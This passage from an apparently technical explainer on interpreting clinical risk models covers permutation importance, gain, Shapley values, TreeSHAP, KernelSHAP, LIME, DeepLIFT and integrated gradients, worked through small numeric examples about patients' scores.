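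It also handles noise inputs better. In Strobl and colleagues' simulation, the scores of noise inputs averaged close to zero however many categories they had. But the score of the input with 20 categories varied most between runs, so a single analysis could still make that input look important.

The score measures error, so it can miss inputs that change individual patients' results. If a model has learned a meaningless pattern from a hospital code, shuffling the code may leave the overall error unchanged while moving some patients above the cut-off and others below it. An auditor can use the same shuffle to count how many decisions change.

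### When inputs are correlated

Shuffling one input breaks its relationships with the others. If we shuffle systolic blood pressure but leave diastolic pressure alone, some patients will have a diastolic pressure above their systolic, which is physically impossible. The model then scores patients unlike any in its training data, and the shuffled input's importance depends partly on its scores for them.

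*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) includes a proof that shuffling an input freely does no harm in a linear model, where the expected score depends only on the input's coefficient and how much the input varies. There is no such guarantee for trees and networks. According to the paper's subtitle, variable importance "requires at least one more model", for example one retrained without the input. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues go further and call methods that shuffle freely flawed. They propose replacements that reduce or eliminate the unrealistic cases. *TRIP* (2025) provides a test for whether such cases have distorted a particular score, and notes that retraining for every input can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

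Correlated inputs share credit in ways that need interpretation, even with realistic patients. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) found that ordinary permutation favours correlated inputs. It proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles an input only among cases with similar values of the inputs it is correlated with. For example, it would shuffle blood pressure only among patients of similar age. According to *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020), this comes closer to measuring what an input contributes beyond the others.

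Whether the ordinary score is biased depends on what it is used for. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports that correlated inputs received a larger share of importance only when some inputs predicted the outcome. This can be an advantage in genetic studies, since correlated markers may help researchers locate the relevant gene. It is less useful for judging whether a particular input's influence is justified.

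*Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* (Wies, Miltenberger and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 60,000 American kidney transplants and found that an index of donor quality had the second-highest permutation importance for survival after the operation. Some of that importance may be due to the recipient's age, a strong predictor of survival. Age is correlated with donor quality because the allocation rules offer better kidneys to patients with a better prognosis. Poor donor quality is the main reason for discarding kidneys, and the index's importance may support that practice less than it appears to.

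To test whether donor quality adds information beyond the other inputs, the researchers predict it from those inputs and keep the remainder, the part they can't explain. They then train a new forest with this remainder in place of the original index. If the importance falls, some of it came from information the index shares with the other inputs. If it stays above zero, donor quality also adds information of its own. The result depends on how well the first model fits, because overfitting leaves too small a remainder and understates the importance of donor quality, while a poor fit leaves too large a remainder.

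This procedure shows where the predictive information comes from, but the new forest is a different model. A simpler check for a model already in use is to shuffle correlated inputs as a group, such as both blood pressure readings. This keeps each pair of values realistic and shows how much the model relies on the two readings together. It doesn't show how much the model relies on each one, and the shuffled pairs can still form unrealistic combinations with inputs outside the group.

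### Where gain is still useful

An auditor with access to the trees can use gain to rule inputs out. If no tree splits on an input, changing its value can't change any patient's score. XGBoost's Python function for importance scores omits such inputs, so postcode's absence from the list is firm evidence that the model doesn't use it directly. Other inputs may still act as proxies for postcode.

Gain is also a quick way to spot mistakes. If one input accounts for 90% of the total, it may contain information from after the decision, such as a drug that only the intensive care unit prescribes. The bias towards inputs with many split points matters less when all the inputs are continuous. Li and Melikechi proved that continuous inputs receive equal shares on average if they are unrelated to the outcome and statistically interchangeable. That removes one objection to comparing the gain of lactate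 and creatinine, though the order of splits can still distort the result.

A developer can check a gain ranking by adding a shuffled copy of every input and retraining. The copies have the same number of possible split points as the originals but no connection with the outcome. Li and Melikechi did this with a thyroid dataset of 25 inputs. A selection procedure based on XGBoost's gain, set to allow about 10% false discoveries, still picked an average of 2.7 shuffled copies, all of them continuous. If a shuffled copy of age outranks diabetes status, the ranking is not evidence that age matters more than diabetes status.

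## Shapley values and LIME for a single patient's score

Gain can't explain why one patient's score is high. Shapley values and LIME can, and they work for any kind of model.

### The patient with fever and cough

As a formula, the Shapley value of input i, its average effect over all orders of adding the inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's average output when we know only the inputs in S, so the last bracket is the change in that average when we also learn i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

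The two small trees used earlier to test gain make the arithmetic easy. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else, and Model B adds 10 whenever there is a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the values of v are:

| What we know | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Fever and cough | 80 | 90 |

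In Model A, fever adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30. Cough's value is also 30. In Model B, fever adds the same amounts, so its value is still 30, but cough now adds 25 or 45, so its value is 35. Model B's two values sum to 65, which is the patient's output of 90 minus the average output of 25. Cough has a higher Shapley value in Model B, which relies on it more, even though its gain is lower there.

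Lundberg and colleagues checked whether people find this division natural. They presented Model A as a disease-risk tree to 34 online participants and asked them to divide the 60-point rise between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. The study supports the equal split for two symptoms, but it doesn't show whether people would understand the attributions of a model with a hundred inputs.

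### Why the division is unique

The Shapley value is the only attribution method with all four of the following properties. The attributions add up to the output minus the average output. Two inputs with the same effect in every set get the same attribution. An input that never changes v gets zero. If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each input's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two.

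Lundberg and Lee (2017) reached the same result in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* from a different list of properties, including one they call consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same whichever other inputs we know, the input's attribution must not fall. They concluded that any additive method not based on Shapley values violates either consistency or the requirement that attributions add up.

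This is a strong argument for the formula, but it applies only once someone has defined v. The theorem doesn't determine what "knowing only the lactate" means for a model that expects forty inputs. Analysts who define v differently get different Shapley values for the same patient and model, and each set satisfies the theorem.

### From one patient to a ranking

To rank inputs for a whole model, analysts usually compute Shapley values for many patients, drop the signs and average. In Model B, where each combination of symptoms is equally common, this gives:

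| Patient | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | +30 | +35 |
| Fever only | +10 | −35 |
| Cough only | −30 | +15 |
| Neither | −10 | −15 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | 20 | 25 |

Cough correctly ranks first. In Model A, both symptoms average 20. The signs have to go because the positive and negative values cancel.

Averaging hides the direction of an effect, and it also hides inputs that matter a great deal to a few patients. Suppose being on dialysis adds 2 to the log-odds and 1% of patients are on it. The attribution is +1.98 for those patients and −0.02 for everyone else, so the average absolute value is only 0.04. An input that shifts every patient's log-odds by 0.04 would have the same average, though it would almost never decide who gets a bed. An auditor should therefore ask for both the bar chart of averages and a plot with one point per patient, which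 Lundberg and colleagues call a SHAP summary plot.

Shapley values also don't show joint effects separately. For the patient with both symptoms in Model B, the two together raise the output by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects (90 − 45 − 50 + 25). The Shapley value gives half of this to each symptom, so 10 of fever's 30 points depend on the cough. Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values report that shared part separately, but they require repeating the calculation for every input.

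### How TreeSHAP makes exact calculation feasible

The formula requires v for every possible set of inputs. With M inputs there are 2^M sets, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. For a tree ensemble, the direct calculation takes time proportional to TL2^M, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in any tree. TreeSHAP reduces this to TLD², where D is the greatest depth of any tree. With 100 inputs and trees of depth 10, the factor 2^M is about 10³⁰, while D² is 100.

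The saving is possible because a patient reaches a leaf after at most D tests, and only the inputs tested affect whether the patient gets there. The original version of TreeSHAP works down each tree. If a test uses an input in the set S, the algorithm follows the patient's own branch. If the input is not in S, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who took it. Instead of repeating this for every set, the algorithm records what proportion of the sets of each size flows down each branch. It keeps the sizes separate because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on them. At the leaves it converts these proportions into credit, then adds up the credit from all the trees.

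Lundberg and colleagues reported that a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs took 0.08 seconds to explain, so speed is no reason to settle for gain when the trees are available.

The software's settings still need checking. According to SHAP's documentation for its tree explainer, the default output is log-odds for a yes-or-no XGBoost model but probability for a random forest from the Python library scikit-learn. Two charts made with the same command can therefore be on different scales. Setting `approximate=True` replaces Shapley values with the Saabas method, which uses only one order of inputs. By default, the software also checks that the attributions add up to the model's output. This catches some errors, but attributions based on an unsuitable definition of v can still pass.

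### KernelSHAP and LIME

KernelSHAP makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each keeping some of the patient's values and replacing the rest with values from reference patients. It records the medical model's output for each copy and fits a linear model to those outputs, with one yes-or-no variable per input for whether the copy kept the patient's value. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

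The weights in this fit are what turn the coefficients into Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that a copy that keeps k of the M inputs must have the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of M. With ten inputs, a copy that keeps one or nine of them gets 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. Copies that keep everything or nothing would get infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the patient's output and the average output exactly.

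For the patient with both symptoms in Model B, the coefficients must therefore sum to 65. Fever alone raises the average output by 20 and cough alone by 25, which leaves 20 of the 65 points to distribute. The best fit has equal errors on the two single-symptom results, so it adds 10 points to each, again giving coefficients of 30 for fever and 35 for cough.

LIME also fits a weighted linear model to altered cases. For text it removes words, and for a scan it replaces patches with the average of their neighbours. But the analyst chooses how quickly the weights fall as a case becomes less like the patient's, and chooses a penalty that keeps the linear model simple. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual choices don't give Shapley values.

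We can see the consequence in Model A. Suppose we apply LIME's approach to the four values of v, without a penalty, and halve the weight for each symptom removed. Fever and cough then get 33.3 each, for a total of 66.7, although the output is only 60 above average. The fitted model predicts 77.8 for the patient instead of 80. With equal weights, each symptom gets 30, but the prediction drops to 75. Both sets of weights are acceptable, because LIME describes the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood whose size the analyst chooses.

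LIME's penalty can shorten the list of reasons, which can be useful when a clinician wants only a few. For a contested decision, KernelSHAP is usually the safer choice because its weights are fixed. Both methods normally use a random sample of altered cases, so their numbers can change from run to run. An auditor can repeat the calculation with new samples and distrust any ranking that changes. Tree ensembles don't require sampling, and for neural networks DeepSHAP is a faster approximation based on DeepLIFT.

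### What to put in place of an absent input

Every version of v needs a way to handle the inputs we are pretending not to know. In practice, the software fills them in with values from other patients. Most models can't accept a blank, and in those that can, such as XGBoost, a blank means that nobody took the measurement, which may itself affect the score. Training a separate model for every set of inputs would take 2^M models and would no longer explain the one that made the decision.

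The marginal (or interventional) rule takes those values from any reference patient, while the conditional (or observational) rule takes them only from patients who match the values we do know. The two rules agree in general only if the inputs are independent, as fever and cough were above. Sarpong and Commey say the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

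Creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, shows how far apart the rules can be. Suppose a model adds 2 points to a patient's score if creatinine is high and ignores a second kidney measure. Half the patients have high creatinine, and the second measure is high in exactly the same patients. For a patient in whom both are high:

| | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, knowing nothing | 1 | 1 |
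| Knowing creatinine | 2 | 2 |
| Knowing the second measure | 1 | 2 |
| Knowing both | 2 | 2 |
| Credit for creatinine | 1 | ½ |
| Credit for the second measure | 0 | ½ |

The rules differ only in the third row. Under the marginal rule, knowing that the second measure is high doesn't affect which creatinine values we fill in, so the average stays at 1. Under the conditional rule, everyone with a high second measure also has high creatinine, so the average rises to 2. The second measure then gets half the credit, even though the model doesn't use it.

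TreeSHAP's original rule instead follows both branches when a split uses an absent input. Lundberg and colleagues presented it as a way to estimate the conditional average, but here it gives 1 to the first measure and 0 to the second, because no tree splits on the second. In trees that split on both measures, the rule takes some of the correlation into account, because the patient counts it uses to weight branches below the first split reflect that correlation.

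SHAP's current tree explainer uses the marginal rule if the analyst supplies a set of reference patients and the tree-path rule otherwise. Readers therefore can't tell which rule was used if a report says only "we used TreeSHAP". For the marginal rule, the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 reference patients.

### The price of each rule

The marginal rule can create patients who could not exist. In the creatinine example, it pairs high creatinine with a normal second measure, a combination that no real patient has. This is harmless there because the model ignores the second measure. But another model could give every real patient the same score and still output 10 when only creatinine is high and 0 when only the second measure is high. The marginal rule would then give creatinine +3 and the second measure −2, and both numbers would depend on the output of 10, which no real patient would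 receive.

The conditional rule avoids such patients, but it gives credit to inputs the model doesn't use and shifts credit between inputs it does use. Chen and colleagues simulated a linear model in which three inputs contribute 1, 2 and 3 points when they are independent. Correlation between inputs moved their shares towards each other. If only the second and third are correlated, their shares approach 2.5 each as the correlation approaches 1, although the model still gives the third more weight.

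The conditional rule is also harder to apply because an analyst must estimate how the absent inputs vary among patients who share the same known values, and there may be few such patients. Chen and colleagues found that the estimates converged more slowly as the correlation between the inputs increased.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional rule, then approximated it with the marginal rule by assuming that inputs are independent. Other researchers tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

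Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation is the right definition. They distinguish a patient's actual creatinine from the number typed into the program, and their argument requires no knowledge of how the disease works. Creatinine and the second kidney measure may share a cause in the body, but the typed numbers are the only causes of the program's output, and changing one leaves the others as they were. To find an input's effect on the output, we should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they normally do, which is the marginal rule.

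The best argument for the conditional rule is that an output for an impossible patient has no clear meaning. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on programs that learn by trial and error, makes this argument. It adds that giving zero credit to unused inputs is less of an advantage than it sounds, since most trained models use every input at least slightly. This second point is weaker when auditing a tree ensemble, which may never split on some of its inputs. It also doesn't answer the objection that the conditional rule moves credit between inputs the model does use.

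Chen and colleagues argued that the choice depends on the purpose. The marginal rule is "true to the model", which suited their loan applicants, and the conditional rule is "true to the data", which suited their search for genes. As an alternative to the conditional rule for the genes, they trained a second linear model with a penalty that spreads weight across correlated genes, then applied the marginal rule. This recovered the true genes about as well as the conditional rule had. Fitting the model took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional averages took six hours on a laptop.

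*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes two models with the same two inputs, which are always equal. One model uses only one input and the other averages both, so they make identical predictions for every real case. The conditional rule gives both models the same explanation, but under the marginal rule, two hospitals that each used one of the models would get different explanations for identical scores. That is correct if the question is which inputs each model uses, and the difference matters when one of the measurements is wrong. If the first hospital's model used only creatinine, and creatinine alone were mistyped, its score would change twice as much as the second hospital's.

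The marginal rule therefore seems the better default for auditing what a model uses, though as a precaution the analyst can group closely related inputs, as with permutation importance. Here, that means treating the two kidney measures as a single input that is either known or absent. The pair then gets a credit of 1 under either rule in all the creatinine examples above.

A marginal Shapley value is also the average of separate Shapley values, each computed against one reference patient. An analyst can therefore look at the separate values to see whether lactate mattered against nearly everyone or only against a few unusual patients. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), a paper on faster computation, uses this averaging property.

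*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) addresses statistical uncertainty under the conditional rule. It notes that two existing packages estimate conditional importance without confidence intervals that have been shown to be reliable, and it develops inference for a global version of the score. Zhu and colleagues' intervals for thinly populated leaves work with marginal, conditional and tree-path filling. Both kinds of interval describe uncertainty under one chosen rule, so they don't cover the difference between rules, which was half of all the credit in the creatinine example.

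### Can Shapley values rank the wrong input first?

In the table for Model B, the patient with only a fever gets +10 for the fever, even though the output without a cough is 0 whether or not there is a fever. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) regard results like this as a basic flaw.

They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of the patient's values that guarantees the output. A set is minimal if removing any value from it would break the guarantee. For the patient with only a fever, the absence of a cough is enough to guarantee an output of 0, so fever is irrelevant.

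Their main example is a model with four yes-or-no inputs. It outputs 1 if the first is "no" and exactly one of the other three is "yes", and 0 otherwise. The patient has "no" for all four. The last three "no" answers guarantee an output of 0, so the first input is irrelevant, while changing any one of the other three would change the output to 1. But the irrelevant input gets the largest attribution, with a Shapley value of 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

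The number is calculated correctly. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, the average output is 3/16. Learning that the first input is "no" doubles this to 3/8, because a "yes" would have ruled out an output of 1. So the first input matters while we know little about the patient, but stops mattering once we know the other three inputs. The Shapley value averages over both situations.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant models that are possible with four yes-or-no inputs. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one patient in 61.7% of the models, and came first for at least one patient in 1.9%. The rates are much lower when we count patients instead of models. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 105,184 of 1,048,544 cases, or about 10%, and came first in fewer than 0.2%.

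*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misranking can occur with any number of yes-or-no inputs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that such models are artificial by pointing to the vast number of counterexamples. Neither argument establishes how often misranking happens in models trained on patient data. Most of the 65,534 models are arbitrary tables of answers, whereas in a clinical risk model a higher lactate usually raises the predicted risk whatever the other inputs are. The misranking rate in hospital models could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

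A second reply is that relevance and the Shapley value measure different things. Raskutti and colleagues argue that no definition of an unimportant input is universally correct, and that researchers should compare only methods that target the same definition. They concede that a Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that an input has no effect, because positive and negative effects can cancel, but they know of no evidence that this is common in practice.

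In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025), the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé no longer reject Shapley values but blame the use of average outputs to define v. In a version of their new example, the output is 1 whenever the first input is "yes". If the first input is "no", the output is 3 when the second is "yes" and −5 when it is "no". A patient with "yes" for both gets an output of 1, and the first input alone guarantees it. Yet the first input's Shapley value is 0 and the second's is 1. Switching between the marginal and conditional rules wouldn't help, because the two inputs are independent.

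They fix this by setting v to 1 if the known inputs guarantee the output and to 0 if they don't. The first input then gets all the credit in this example. In the four-input example, the first input gets zero and the other three get a third each. Another 2025 paper, *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, defines more scores using the same idea of relevance.

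The researchers compared their score with SHAP on a range of standard datasets and found essentially no correlation between the two rankings. They take this as evidence against SHAP, but it would also be expected if the scores measure different things. The new score doesn't show whether an input pushed the output up or down. Checking every possible case is also impractical for large models, so their software checks the guarantee only against a sample, which may not fully reflect the model.

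The objection matters most when someone takes a large Shapley value to mean that changing the input would have changed the result. To support that claim, an auditor has to change the input and rerun the model. Four runs are enough in the four-input example. Changing the first input leaves the output at 0, while changing any one of the others turns it to 1.

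## DeepLIFT and integrated gradients for neural networks

KernelSHAP can explain a neural network, but it must run the network many times for each patient, and a scan has far more inputs than a set of blood results. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 runs. Computing a gradient takes much less work, because one backward pass gives the slopes for all the inputs, but a gradient on its own can miss the inputs that matter most. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients correct this by measuring how the output changes over the whole distance from a reference input to the patient's input.

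### Why the gradient alone fails

Suppose a made-up network takes two warning signs, low blood pressure (x₁) and high lactate (x₂), each coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. It computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output is 0 if the patient has neither sign and 1 if the patient has one or both. For a patient with both, 1 − x₁ − x₂ equals −1, which the max function replaces with 0. Changing x₁ or x₂ slightly leaves the expression negative, so the output stays at 1 and both slopes are zero. A gradient-based attribution would therefore give neither sign any credit.

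Removing one sign at a time also fails, because the other sign keeps the output at 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network like this to illustrate saturation, in which inputs have already had their full effect. With "neither sign" as the reference, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give each sign ½, as the Shapley value does.

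Gradients can also change abruptly. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x − 10). A common shortcut multiplies the gradient by the input's value. This gives 0 at x = 9.9 and 10.1 at x = 10.1, although the output has risen only from 0 to 0.1. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 gives 0.1 at x = 10.1.

### DeepLIFT step by step

DeepLIFT runs the network on the reference and on the patient, and records every unit's output both times. A unit's output for the reference is its reference activation. For the patient with both signs, the values are:

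| Quantity | Reference | Patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| z = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = max(0, z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | +1 |

DeepLIFT then works backwards from the output. For each step it calculates a multiplier, which is the contribution C of one quantity to the next, divided by the first quantity's difference from its reference:

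m(x→y) = C(x→y) / Δx

A multiplier is like a slope, but it covers the whole distance from the reference instead of a tiny change. To connect an input x to the final output through a layer of units u₁, u₂ and so on, DeepLIFT multiplies along each route and adds up the routes, as the chain rule does for slopes:

m(x→y) = Σⱼ m(x→uⱼ) × m(uⱼ→y)

An input's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from the reference. The attributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta.

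The multipliers come from three rules. For weighted sums, the Linear rule uses the weight itself, which here is −1 from x₁ to z and −1 from h to y. For functions of a single quantity, such as max(0, z), the Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input, which here is −1 / −2 = ½. The product of the multipliers from x₁ to y is −1 × ½ × −1 = ½. x₁ differs from its reference by 1, so its attribution is ½ × 1 = ½. The calculation for x₂ is the same.

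The third rule, RevealCancel, separates the contributions that raise a unit's input (Δ⁺) from those that lower it (Δ⁻). For a function f whose input has the reference value z⁰, the increases get

½ [f(z⁰ + Δ⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δ⁻)]

RevealCancel averages the effect of adding the increases before the decreases and the effect of adding them after, which is a Shapley value for two players. It credits the decreases in the same way. When all the contributions point in the same direction, as they do here, RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale.

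Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the log-odds, because contributions are hard to see when the probability is near 0 or 100%, as in the earlier example of the triage note. For a model with several classes, they take an input's contribution to each class and subtract its average contribution across all the classes. For example, if an input adds 2 to the ward score, 2 to the intermediate unit score and 5 to the intensive care score, the average is 3 and the adjusted contributions are −1, −1 and +2.

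### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, kept the ordinary gradient but calculated it at many points between the reference x′ and the patient x. The attribution of input i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient. The integral is the average slope of F with respect to the input along the straight line between them. In the two-sign network, both inputs equal α along this line. Each slope is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each averages ½ and each sign gets an attribution of ½.

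The software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With 10 points ending at the patient, and the slope at the bend counted as zero, only the four points before the bend contribute, so each sign gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 100 points, each sign gets 0.49. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is off. This check detects numerical error but not a badly chosen reference, because the exact integral gives the correct total for any reference.

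The case for integrated gradients rests on a list of axioms, which includes counterparts to all four properties of the Shapley value. Another axiom requires that if the patient and the reference differ in only one input and have different outputs, that input must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient can violate this axiom.

Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that always give the same output to get the same attributions. DeepLIFT can violate it. Sundararajan and colleagues built two such networks. For inputs that are never negative, the first calculates x₁ − 1 − x₂ and replaces a negative result with zero. The second calculates x₁ − 1, replaces a negative result with zero, subtracts x₂ and again replaces a negative result with zero. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a reference of 0 for both inputs, the attributions are:

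| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, either network | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rescale, first network | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rescale, second network | 2 | −1 |

A vendor could therefore reorganise a network without changing any patient's score and still change the Rescale attributions. RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks here, but DeepLIFT does not guarantee that equivalent networks get the same attributions. Sarpong and Commey note that Rescale nevertheless converges to integrated gradients as the differences from the reference become small.

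Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give four replacement sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. As with Shapley values, the axioms don't determine which reference to use.

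Integrated gradients has also helped find mistakes in networks. In a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a biological target, several atoms got identical attributions despite having different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a flaw in how the network combined data on atoms and bonds. In another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the attributions showed that the name "Charles" pushed the output towards "yes or no".

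### When the lower of two values sets the score

The methods can also disagree when every calculation is correct. Suppose a made-up fitness score for transplant candidates is the lower of a heart score, x₁, and a lung score, x₂. A network can compute this as

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

A candidate with 10 for the heart and 6 for the lungs scores 6. With a reference of 0 for both, the attributions are:

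| Method | Heart (10) | Lungs (6) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 6 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 |

Integrated gradients raises both scores in proportion, so the heart score stays above the lung score all the way from the reference to the patient. The output changes only with the lower score, so the method attributes all 6 points to the lung score.

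Rescale reaches the same result by a different calculation. The max function's input and output both rise from 0 to 4, so its multiplier is 1. The heart contributes 10 directly and -10 through the max function, for a total of 0. The lungs contribute 6 through the max function.

RevealCancel averages each input's effect on the max function over both orders. The heart's increase of 10 adds 10 to the function's output if it comes first, but only 4 if it comes after the lungs' decrease of 6, because the first 6 points only bring the input back to zero. The average is 7, and the formula subtracts the max function, so the heart gets 10 − 7 = 3. The lungs' decrease changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by −6 if it comes second. The average is −3, which the subtraction turns into +3 for the lungs. The Shapley value also divides the score equally, because neither organ can raise the minimum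 alone and whichever comes second adds all 6 points.

Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. If the candidate wants to know what would raise the score, attributing 0 to the heart and 6 to the lungs is the better answer, since only better lungs would help. But an auditor who took the heart's attribution of 0 to mean that the model ignores the heart would be wrong, because a heart score of 0 would bring the total down to 0. This attribution is also unstable. With a heart score of 6.1 and a lung score of 6, the lungs get the full attribution, but it all shifts to the heart if the heart score falls to 5.9.

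*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* explains why RevealCancel matches the Shapley value here. Rescale treats all of a unit's inputs as one group, while RevealCancel separates increases from decreases. Each rule calculates exact Shapley values for its groups, then divides each group's credit in proportion to its members' contributions. In this example, each RevealCancel group has only one member. When a group has more than one, the division can be wrong. For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 5) at x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 2, both rules give 2.25 and 0.75, but the Shapley values are 2 and 1.

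Shrikumar and colleagues found the same weakness in a network trained to predict whether simulated DNA sequences contained both of two short patterns. Rescale and integrated gradients occasionally gave no positive credit to a pattern that was clearly present. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in every layer added noise. The statement "We used DeepLIFT" is therefore incomplete without the rule used in each layer.

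### DeepSHAP and chains of models

DeepSHAP adapts DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values, but the name covers two procedures. According to *Explaining a Series of Models*, the original version ran DeepLIFT once, against the average of the reference patients. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP as running DeepLIFT against each reference and averaging the attributions.

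The two procedures agree for a linear model but can differ a lot for any other model. Suppose a network adds a point for every unit of lactate above 4, and the patient's lactate is 6, worth 2 points. Two reference patients have lactates of 1 and 7. The first procedure compares the patient with their average, 4, which is worth 0 points, so lactate gets +2. The second compares the patient with each reference patient separately, so lactate gets +2 against the one at 1 and −1 against the one at 7, an average of +0.5. This average is the marginal Shapley value described earlier.

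*Explaining a Series of Models* introduced G-DeepSHAP, which averages attributions over separate references and passes them through a chain of different models. For example, a hospital might buy a network that turns vital signs and blood results into a severity score, then feed that score and the patient's age into its own tree ensemble. Explaining only the ensemble would show that the severity score matters, but not which vital signs or blood results raised it.

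Suppose a patient's severity score is 4 points higher than a reference patient's. TreeSHAP attributes +1.0 in the ensemble's log-odds to severity and +0.5 to age. DeepLIFT attributes 3 of the 4 severity points to lactate and 1 to blood pressure. Each severity point contributes 1.0 ÷ 4 = 0.25, so lactate gets +0.75 and blood pressure +0.25. With age's +0.5, the attributions still add up to 1.5. G-DeepSHAP repeats this for every reference patient and averages the results.

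The hospital and the vendor can do this without sharing their models, as long as they use the same reference patients. The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated bank that used separate fraud and credit scores. In that simulation, G-DeepSHAP ran several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP, and its attributions performed about as well when the researchers replaced the top-ranked inputs.

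The chain can also end with the model's error. The researchers trained a tree ensemble to predict deaths in American health-survey data, then changed weight from kilograms to pounds in two later survey rounds. The model treated a higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights led it to misclassify many people who had died. Attributions for the error revealed the problem in that group but didn't show it clearly among survivors.

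G-DeepSHAP is faster but less reliable than exact methods. If lactate raised the severity score by 3 and blood pressure lowered it by 3, severity would equal its reference value and both inputs would get zero for that comparison, even if each had a large effect separately. G-DeepSHAP also lacks guarantees such as implementation invariance. The researchers suggest using it for debugging and for finding patterns to investigate. They say that high-stakes decisions may need exact methods or interpretable models, and allocating an intensive-care bed seems to be such a decision.

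### An early use in intensive care

*ISeeU* (Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, 2019) was among the first papers to apply DeepLIFT to intensive care. Its network predicted death from 22 inputs over the first 48 hours of a stay, using data from 22,413 patients at a Boston hospital. In cross-validation, the network gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived about 87% of the time. The researchers rescaled every input to average zero and used zero as the reference, so DeepLIFT compared each patient with an average one.

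One 20-year-old patient, who died, had a predicted risk of 58%. The components of the coma scale raised this prediction most, and young age lowered it most. Across the validation patients, the coma scale again ranked first, followed by age. These results make medical sense, but the study didn't test whether they described the network correctly.

The researchers copied fixed inputs, such as age and type of admission, into all 48 hours. The network treats each copy as a separate input, so the same fact got different attributions at different hours, sometimes with opposite signs. The hourly attributions for these inputs have no medical meaning, though their total may. Admission after surgery lowered the 20-year-old's prediction, although it tended to raise risk across the dataset, so a global chart would have shown the wrong sign for this patient.

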